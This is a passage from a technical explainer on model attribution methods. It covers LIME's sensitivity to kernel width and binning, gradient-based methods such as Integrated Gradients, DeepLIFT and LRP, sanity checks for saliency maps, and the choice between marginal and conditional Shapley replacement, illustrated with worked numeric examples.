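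| Width σ | q | Scores | Intercept | Surrogate's prediction for (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | (2, 0.50, 0.50) | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.56 | (2, 0.56, 0.56) | −0.32 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 0.73 | (2, 0.73, 0.73) | −0.53 | 2.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | (2, 0.98, 0.98) | −0.96 | 3.00 |
| near 0 | 1 | (2, 1, 1) | −1 | 3 |

As the kernel narrows, the scores approach the occlusion scores and the surrogate becomes exact at the original input. The scores now sum to 4, and an intercept of −1 makes up the difference between that sum and the prediction. A close fit near the input therefore does not guarantee completeness. The kernel's width determines whether the score for x₂ describes its effect when half of the other features are missing or when nearly all are present.

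### Slopes and bins in tables

LIME can also fit its surrogate to the feature values themselves instead of masks. A coefficient is then a local slope, not a contribution. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, convert it into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's distance from a reference value:

contribution of feature i = φᵢ · (xᵢ − rᵢ)

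The reference value rᵢ is the feature's average in the training data. In the running example, samples very close to (1,1,1) would give slopes of about 2, 2 and 1. The slope for x₂ is twice the slope for x₃ because the formula squares x₂, a difference the masks could not show. With a reference value of 0, x₂ contributes 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. With a reference value of 0.5, it contributes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, although its slope is the same.

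Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that the software's coefficients are per standard deviation of the training data. For the investor whose final capital rises by $10 for each dollar in the second investment, the coefficient is $5,000 if the standard deviation of that investment is $500. Someone who invested $1,000 more than average is two standard deviations above it, so the contribution is $10,000.

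By default, the software divides each numerical feature into quartiles of the training data, and the scores are slopes only if the user turns this off. To create a sample, the software picks one of the four quartiles at random for each feature and then draws a value from it. The mask records whether that quartile contains the input's value. A score then compares the average output when the feature is in the input's quartile with the average output when it is in the other three. One advantage is that the explanation can refer to a range, such as "income between $30,000 and $45,000".

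Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME's calculation depends only on which quartile each of the input's feature values falls in. Any two inputs that share a quartile on every feature therefore get the same explanation, apart from random error. If the model's outputs for them differ, the surrogate can't match both, so completeness fails. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a quartile boundary can get quite different explanations.

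### How a feature the model uses can score zero

For a linear model, the score under this default is the feature's slope times the difference between the average sampled value in the input's own quartile and the average over the other three quartiles. The score is therefore zero whenever these averages are equal, however steep the slope.

Income could easily get a score of zero even if the model relies on nothing else. Suppose the sampled incomes average $10,000, $20,000, $35,000 and $75,000 in the four quartiles. The average over the first, second and fourth is $35,000, so an applicant in the third quartile gets a score of zero for income. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect by changing the number of bins. They used a linear model with ten features, all spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an input near the middle of each range. With four bins, the features had clear scores.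 With five, all the scores were close to zero because the input fell in the middle bin, which has the same average as the other four together.

An earlier analysis by the same researchers found that the kernel width could also cause this. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a simplified LIME in which a sample's weight depends on its actual distance from the input, not on the number of features in different bins. For a linear model, the coefficients are again proportional to the slopes, but the two averages now include the kernel's weights and so depend on its width. They coincide at the width

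ν² = s² · (xᵢ − m) / (m − μ)

where μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation and m is the midpoint of the input's bin. Such a width exists only if the input is farther from the mean than the midpoint is, in the same direction. For example, take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an input value of 0.5. The quartile runs from 0 to about 0.67, and the score vanishes at a width of about 0.69.

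They demonstrated this with the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight unused features. At a kernel width of 1, the scores were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, x₂ scored about zero, even though the kernel was still wide enough to detect x₁.

With the software's own weights, the width has no effect on the scores of a linear model, as the later analysis shows, but it does matter for other models. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a nonlinear model on wine data and found a feature whose score passed through zero and changed sign as they varied the width. Mardaoui and Garreau found in a text experiment that the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default for text unsatisfactory. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend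 a wide kernel and find the default reasonable.

LIME can also give a high score to a feature that has no effect near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a function of two features that was flat except for one bump. LIME gave the first feature a high score even for inputs far from the bump, provided they were in the same bin as the bump for that feature. The software measures distance by counting how many features are in different bins, regardless of how far apart their values are. Such shared bins are less common when there are many features.

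The same analysis also shows that a feature the model doesn't use scores zero, apart from random error, and that a feature's score for a sum of models is the sum of its scores for each model. If a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

### Variation between runs

The formulas above describe the scores LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. Each run draws new samples, so the scores differ somewhat between runs. Later tests found LIME less stable than Ribeiro and colleagues expected when they wrote that the weights would make it "fairly robust to sampling noise." *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs on a single patient in a breast cancer dataset, with five features selected each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

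In the running example, the surrogate can't reproduce the interaction between x₂ and x₃, so it is off by 1/4 on every mask. In a random sample, these errors do not cancel exactly. With 100 equally weighted samples, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, even the score for x₁, which sampling feature orders would give exactly. Limiting the explanation to two features makes the scores vary more. The Lasso will choose x₁ and whichever of x₂ and x₃ looks stronger in the sample, so one run will give scores of about (2, 1/2, 0) and the next perhaps (2, 0, 1/2). *S-LIME* also identifies the Lasso as a cause.

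Tables have another source of variation because the software draws a random value within each bin, a step that words and superpixels do not need (*Explainability Fact Sheets*, 2019).

Researchers measure this problem by repeating LIME on the same input. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes one index for whether the runs select the same features and another for whether the coefficients agree. In a study mainly about binning a feature before the model receives it, Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs than KernelSHAP. But the comparison favoured KernelSHAP, which used 60,000 altered inputs (1,500 coalitions with 40 background inputs each), while LIME used 5,000.

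The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. *S-LIME* uses a statistical test to decide how many are enough, but Tan and colleagues note that this greatly increases the computing time. According to *BayLIME* (2020), limiting the number of model runs to save time makes the explanations less consistent.

Other remedies change what LIME estimates. DLIME replaces the random samples with a cluster of training examples near the input, so it returns the same answer every time. But *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate may describe the model badly where there are few such examples. BayLIME can combine the samples with prior knowledge about the scores, which makes the scores more stable but also dependent on what the user already believed. OptiLIME chooses a kernel width that balances stability against the surrogate's fit, but changing the width also changes what the scores measure. In the running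 example, moving from a very narrow kernel to a very wide one would halve the scores of x₂ and x₃.

Tan and colleagues trace much of the instability to narrow kernels. With 20 superpixels and σ = 0.25, their formula assigns a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ to an image with half its superpixels removed. Almost no samples then influence the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls all the scores towards zero. On 100 photographs, different runs agreed on only about 11 of their 20 highest-scoring superpixels, even with more than 2,000 samples. However, this kernel uses Euclidean distance. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default, the same image gets a weight of about 0.5, so these results may overstate the problem for ordinary users.

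They solve this by dropping the weights and keeping each superpixel with probability q, which gives the same scores as the number of samples grows. They report stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples at σ = 0.25. But at that width, q is so close to 1 that each superpixel has about a one in nine million chance of being removed. If the program follows the formula, 400 samples of an image with 20 superpixels will almost certainly all be the unaltered image, and repeated runs will agree only because no superpixel was removed. The evidence is more convincing at larger widths, where their method also needed fewer samples than LIME. They propose another version that adds small random changes to the pixel values and needs no reference input, but its coefficients are slopes rather than effects of a feature being present.

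*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly fifty variants of LIME. About half have no public code, and many of the papers compare their variant only with the original method, so there is little evidence on which variant best fixes LIME's problems.

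## How do gradient methods compute a contribution?

Gradient methods use the model's internal structure, whereas Shapley-value methods and LIME need only its outputs for many altered inputs. A neural network is a chain of simple operations. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to combine the slopes of these operations, working backwards from the output, and computes the slope of the output with respect to every feature at once. This takes about as much computation as a few runs of the model, however many features the input has. Much of the work on gradient methods has gone into turning these slopes into contributions.

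### Why a slope is not enough

The running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²x₃, has the partial derivatives 2, 2x₂x₃ and x₂². At the input (1,1,1) the gradient is (2,2,1), so raising x₂ by 0.01 would raise the output by about 0.02. Setting x₂ to zero would lower the output by only 1, so the derivative of 2 does not mean that x₂ supplied 2 of the 3 units of output. For image classifiers, researchers usually display the gradient as a saliency map, in which a pixel's brightness shows the size of its partial derivative.

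Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives a score in units of output:

Gradient×Input score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model, this score is the coefficient times the value, which is the feature's exact contribution relative to zero. It would credit the two investments from the first section with $105,000 and $10,000. In the running example every value is 1, so the scores are again (2,2,1). They sum to 5, although the output is 3. The term 2x₁ counts once, but x₂²x₃ counts three times, because it multiplies three factors (x₂, x₂ and x₃) and each factor gets credit for the whole product.

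Gradient×Input can also understate a feature's contribution. The function from the first section, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), rises to 1 and then goes flat. Its slope at x = 2 is zero, so Gradient×Input gives 2 × 0 = 0. This problem, called saturation, is common in classifiers that output a probability. If a sigmoid function turns a score into a probability p, its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but less than 0.01 at p = 0.99. Gradient×Input can therefore assign small contributions to the features that made the prediction confident.

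### Adding up slopes along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, to solve this. Their method measures the slopes all the way from the reference input r to the actual input x. It moves every feature at the same relative pace along the straight line r + α(x − r), where α goes from 0 to 1. When α grows by a small amount dα, feature i moves by (xᵢ − rᵢ)dα and changes the output by about that distance times its current slope. Adding up these changes gives

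IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + α(x − r)) dα

The score is the change in the feature times the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the path. In the saturation example, x moves from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which matches the change in the output.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(α) = f(r + α(x − r)) be the output at each point on the line, so that g(0) = f(r) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

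g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + α(x − r))

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the scores. Therefore

f(x) − f(r) = Σᵢ IGᵢ

For the running example with reference (0,0,0), the path passes through the points (α,α,α):

| Feature | Slope at (α,α,α) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
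| x₂ | 2α² | 2/3 |
| x₃ | α² | 1/3 |

The scores (2, 2/3, 1/3) sum to 3. Here x₂ gets twice as much of the interaction as x₃ because the formula squares x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that for any product of powers measured from the reference, each feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. In x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, for example, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output. They consider this fairer than the Shapley value's equal split.

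Sundararajan and colleagues also used the scores to find faults in models. In a network that predicted whether molecules were chemically active, several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. A design flaw made the network treat those atoms alike. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, the scores showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence that a question needed a yes-or-no answer.

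### Is the straight line the only reasonable path?

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1974, and economists use it to divide the cost of a shared project among participants with different demands. All the demands grow from zero to their full amounts in fixed proportion, and each participant pays the marginal cost of their own demand along the way. The ordinary Shapley value instead adds participants one at a time, each with their full demand, and averages the cost each one adds over every possible order.

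*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the method with axioms. Besides completeness and linearity, it requires that a feature score zero if the function does not depend on it. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The plain gradient violates sensitivity in the saturation example. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Symmetry preservation requires equal scores for two features if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the input and the reference.

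By the same proof, any path from the reference to the input gives a complete set of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods are the only ones that satisfy most of these axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, later work found counterexamples to both claims. Averages over several paths satisfy the same axioms as single paths, and the Shapley value is one such average, with one path for each order of the features. Preserving symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values, so the path can bend in other cases.

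Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding two conditions. First, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their reference values to their actual values. The only methods that meet this condition and also satisfy completeness, linearity and zero scores for unused features are those that average over paths that never turn back. Second, the scores must not depend on units, so a temperature gets the same score in Fahrenheit as in Celsius. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only Integrated Gradients meets this second condition and preserves symmetry.

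Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness without assuming a path. One version requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. They admit that this requirement, which makes sense for investors in a common fund, is less obviously suitable for explaining a model. They doubt that any single method is best for every purpose.

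The condition about units covers only rescaling and shifting. If we replaced x₂ in the running example with its square, u = x₂², the model would become 2x₁ + ux₃ and make the same predictions, but Integrated Gradients would give (2, 1/2, 1/2). The larger share for x₂ in the original model therefore depends on how the feature is encoded, and the axioms do not determine which encoding is right.

### Approximating the integral

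Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + (k/m)(x − r)), for k = 1, …, m

In the running example, the approximation improves as follows:

| Steps m | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 1) | 5 |
| 10 | (2, 0.77, 0.39) | 3.16 |
| 100 | (2, 0.68, 0.34) | 3.02 |
| exact | (2, 0.67, 0.33) | 3 |

With one step and a reference of zero, the method is the same as Gradient×Input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(r) and adding steps if the two differ too much. Measuring the slope in the middle of each step also reduces the error. With ten steps, this would bring the sum in the running example to 2.9975.

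The check tests only the sum, so it can miss errors in individual scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that Integrated Gradients is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) when the path runs from (0,0) to (1,1), because the function has a kink wherever the two features are equal, and they are equal along the whole path. Software will still return scores that sum to 1 and pass the check, but the scores can depend on how the programmer writes the function. If the programmer writes it as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software uses the common convention that max(0, z) has slope 0 at z = 0, all the credit goes to x₂. If the programmer swaps x₁ and x₂ in that expression, all the credit goes to x₁.

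### Averaging over noise or over references

In deep networks, the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, which makes saliency maps look grainy. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGradᵢ = average over ε of ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + ε)

where each entry of ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the running example the scores are (2, 2, 1 + σ²). At σ = 1, x₃ ties with x₂, although its slope at the actual input is half as large. Sarpong and Commey explain that the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the average of the original outputs nearby. Some versions average the absolute values of the slopes, and those scores are not the gradient of any smoothed model.

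SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, so its scores need not sum to the gap. It helps with saturation only if the noise reaches a part of the function that isn't flat. In the saturation example with σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.16. A variant called VarGrad uses the variance of the slopes, so it would give x₁ in the running example a score of zero, because the slope of x₁ never changes.

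Expected gradients instead averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs drawn from background data:

EGᵢ = average over r and α of (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + α(x − r))

Each sample uses a random reference and a random point on the line between that reference and the input, so it needs only one gradient. Suppose the background data consist of (0,0,0) and (1,1,0). The second reference differs from the input only in x₃, so it gives scores of (0,0,1). Averaging these with the first reference's scores, (2, 2/3, 1/3), gives (1, 1/3, 2/3). These sum to 2, which equals the prediction of 3 minus the average reference output of 1. The method is also called GradientSHAP, but its scores are not generally Shapley values. With (0,0,0) as the only reference, it returns the Integrated Gradients scores for the running example, not the Shapley values (2, 1/2, 1/2).

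### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the reference and records how much each neuron's value differs. Its Rescale rule replaces each neuron's slope with a multiplier, the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT then combines the multipliers backwards through the network, as backpropagation does with slopes, and multiplies the result by xᵢ − rᵢ. In the saturation example, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 and max(0, 1 − x) falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2 and x scores 1. Another rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately.

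DeepLIFT's scores are complete and need only one backward pass, but they depend on how the network computes its output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* demonstrates this with two networks that compute the same function:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At the input (3,1), both networks return 1. With reference (0,0), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, because the networks subtract 1 in different neurons. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. This example shows that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is not implementation invariant, although Sarpong and Commey list it as such.

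Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output f(x), which it calls relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the part that the network's constant terms, called biases, absorb. The scores therefore divide up the output rather than its difference from a chosen reference.

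*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes one of the LRP family of rules, the αβ-rule, which divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions and weights the two parts by α and −β, with α − β = 1. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. The basic rule passes back 3 and −1. The αβ-rule passes back 4 and −2 with α = 2 and β = 1, and 2 and 0 with α = 1 and β = 0. All three pairs sum to 2. In a network without biases whose only nonlinear function is max(0, z), the basic rule gives the same scores as Gradient×Input.

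The running example's DeepLIFT and LRP scores depend on the network that computes its formula, not just on the formula. Both methods also need a separate rule for multiplying one feature by another. The same difficulty arises in transformers, because the weights they give to different parts of the input depend on the input itself. Some transformer versions of LRP treat those weights as fixed.

### What the model must provide

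All these methods need access to the model's internal calculations, or at least to its gradients. They also need inputs that can change gradually. Words can't, so for text the software differentiates with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word. This gives each word many scores, which the user has to combine into one.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require the model's output to be continuous, because the completeness proof relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus, which fails if the output jumps. Isolated kinks, such as the one in max(0, z), do no harm because they take up no length of the path.

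A decision tree's output changes only in jumps. The tree from the Shapley section, which returns 1 when x₂ and x₃ both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, has a slope of zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the slope is undefined. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up zeros and gives both features a score of 0, although the output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Using more steps does not help, because the whole change happens at a single point on the path. SmoothGrad also returns zero, since the slope is zero at every noisy copy of the input. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output would reveal the failure. TreeSHAP avoids this problem because it does not use slopes.

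### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

An edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird in an image without using any model. A saliency map that outlines the bird may therefore look like a good explanation of why a network recognised it, even if the map doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* and reported that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks.

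Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), objected in *A Note about* that the result for their method came from how the researchers had compared the maps. The comparison ignored the signs of the scores and included black pixels. About 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and with a black reference image they score zero whatever the network has learned. With the signs restored, the rank correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks fell to zero. When they ignored the signs but excluded black pixels, it was still about 0.4. They found the same correlation between the two products when they multiplied one image by two different sets of random numbers, because both products contain that image.

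The expanded study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), compared maps both with and without the signs of their values. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either layer by layer from the output back to the input or in a single layer at a time. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They argue that if an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after such shuffling, it could not have explained the relationship between scans and diagnoses. They used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

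The tests included two methods made for image networks. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation by discarding negative values that pass backwards through a max(0, z) neuron. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of important regions.

| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
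| Grad-CAM | changes | changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients | signs change, but the object stays visible | signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still highlights the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation was unsuitable for debugging a model. For Integrated Gradients, the conclusion depends on whether the user looks at the signed numbers or the picture. The method multiplies an average slope by the difference between the input and the reference, so the object's shape remains visible in the picture even when the slopes are random.

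In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the test to more methods that modify backpropagation. DeepLIFT passed, but several common LRP rules failed. They proved why the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 fails. It passes back only positive relevance, so each layer mixes the relevance with nonnegative weights, and after many layers the mixture hardly depends on where the relevance started. For example, suppose that each of two neurons passes 3/4 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 1/4 to the other. If all the relevance starts on one neuron, the split after ten layers is about 50.05% to 49.95%, and starting on the other neuron reverses those figures. On a photograph, this rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The basic LRP rule does not have this problem, because negative values keep the results from different starting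 points distinct. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists LRP as passing the test without distinguishing between the rules.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They noted that a digit is the only object in its image, so a map might highlight it even for a random network. Two similar maps would then reveal little about the method. They designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of the image. One network was trained on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

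Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test gives noisy maps better scores. A method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score, because any two of its maps would have nothing in common. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the output cannot respond to it either, so a good method should give the grass a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When they covered image regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the influential regions better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did.

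These objections make the test a poor way to rank methods. A method that gives the same map for a cat and a dog is still flawed, though, because Sixt and colleagues' proof does not depend on comparing a trained network with a random one.

Later results depend on the measure of similarity and on which layers the researchers randomise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that the plain gradient changed a great deal, while a variant of LRP kept a rank correlation of about 1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer and found that Integrated Gradients changed more than the other methods. The network's built-in importance map remained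 similar to the original by one measure, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth hardly more than would be expected by chance.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes relevance takes through the network rather than the finished maps. This comparison can distinguish a trained network from a randomised one even when their maps look alike, so part of the difference is lost when a method reduces its calculation to one number per pixel.

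SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially in the 2018 test with shuffled labels, but the method did less well in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a network that detects crop diseases. On 40 images, its maps kept a correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the researchers randomised the classifier and the last block of layers. The correlation fell to 0.32 when they also randomised several earlier blocks. *FedXCrop* attributes the similarity to low-level image structure that does not depend on what the classifier learned. Another possible cause, based on Binder and colleagues' argument, is that the earlier layers were still trained and may already have determined which parts of a leaf could affect the output.

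## What takes the place of an absent feature?

Most calculations so far for the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²x₃, have compared the input (1,1,1) with the reference (0,0,0). Suppose a user chooses (0,1,0) instead, perhaps because x₂ usually equals 1. The output for the reference is still 0, so the gap is still 3. But x₂ now has the same value in the reference as in the input, so it makes no difference whether it is present or absent. With x₂ fixed at 1, the function reduces to 2x₁ + x₃, and x₃ gets the whole unit that it used to share with x₂:

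| Method | Reference (0,0,0) | Reference (0,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Occlusion | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| LIME with a very wide kernel | (2, 1/2, 1/2) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Shapley values | (2, 1/2, 1/2) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 2/3, 1/3) | (2, 0, 1) |

The model and its prediction are the same in both columns, and so is the plain gradient, because it uses no reference. Gradient×Input implicitly uses zero as its reference.

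*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that a variable that looks important may just be the one whose value differs most from the reference. Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence on the reference a fault only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present their scores as the only possible ones.

### Fixed, marginal and conditional replacement

For Shapley values, the comparison enters through the value function v(S). Write x_S for the actual values of the features in coalition S and S̄ for the absent features. There are three common choices:

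Single reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)

Marginal replacement: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

Conditional replacement: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal replacement fills in the absent features with values from inputs drawn at random from the background data, whatever values the present features have, and averages the model's predictions over these draws. Conditional replacement averages only over inputs that match the present features. If age is present and time in the current job is absent, marginal replacement may give a 19-year-old loan applicant 30 years in their job, whereas conditional replacement would give them a short job history.

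Many papers call marginal replacement "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where realistic inputs lie. In their comparison of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues say these two approaches are by far the most common in practice.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that marginal scores are averages of single-reference scores. If half the background inputs are (0,0,0) and half are (0,1,0), the Shapley scores for the running example are (2, 1/4, 3/4), halfway between the two columns of the table. Merrick and Taly therefore interpret a score as part of a contrast between the explained input and a chosen group of other inputs. Conditional scores are not averages of single-reference scores, because the group of matching inputs changes with the coalition.

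The two kinds of replacement agree when the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how far apart they can be when one feature is an exact copy of another. Their model is f(x) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1,1), the value functions are:

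| Features present | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Under marginal replacement, x₁ is still 0 half the time when only x₂ is present, so x₂ never adds anything and x₁ gets the whole gap. Under conditional replacement, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so whichever feature is added first contributes 1/2 and the other contributes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 1/4, even though the model never uses x₂.

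### Should the scores describe the model or the data?

Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result a mistake. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number that a program receives. Two recorded values may always match in the data, but a programmer can still set one input and leave the other alone. In the notation of causal inference, do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets these values instead of observing them. Setting some inputs does not affect the others, so

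E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

which is marginal replacement. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because it concerns only how the program's inputs determine its output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was the right quantity all along.

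Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional replacement gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They also found that conditional scores can fail to distinguish between features when the data contain few exact matches. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, one value is enough to identify that patient. Whichever feature is added first then gets credit for the whole gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, so after averaging over the orders all ten features score the same. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. A program can average over patients with similar values instead, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be.

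Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Suppose nine of ten applicants are men, five of the men lift well, and the woman does not. For a man who lifts well, marginal replacement gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. Conditional replacement gives 0.05 to each, which could lead an auditor to think the model considers lifting ability.

Marginal scores also depend on the data. A model that recommends only men who lift well treats the two features alike, but marginal replacement gives 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. Sex scores low because most applicants in the comparison are also men.

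Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prefer conditional replacement. They want v(S) to be the prediction someone should expect from the model if they knew only the features in S, and the conditional average is the guess that minimizes expected squared error. They warn that KernelSHAP's assumption of independent features can produce very misleading explanations, even for a linear model. Their experiments measure accuracy against the exact conditional scores, so the results show which methods estimate those scores well but cannot show whether they are the right scores to estimate.

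Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer more direct evidence. They object that marginal replacement runs the model on inputs unlike any in its training data, such as an image that combines pixels from two handwritten digits. They tested the effect on a model that detects outliers. In ordinary examples, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation should give those five the highest scores. Marginal replacement failed to do this for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when noise was highest. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement failed because its mixed inputs often contained mismatches of their own, which the model flagged as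 outliers.

In that experiment, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data. Users normally have to estimate it for every coalition, which adds another source of error. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to do this with general-purpose models for tables. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal replacement by default, while the shapr package, which began with Aas and colleagues' work, offers many conditional estimators. Frye and colleagues found that scores from the older version of TreeSHAP, which follows both branches at an absent feature, roughly followed the marginal ones, so that version does not solve the problem.

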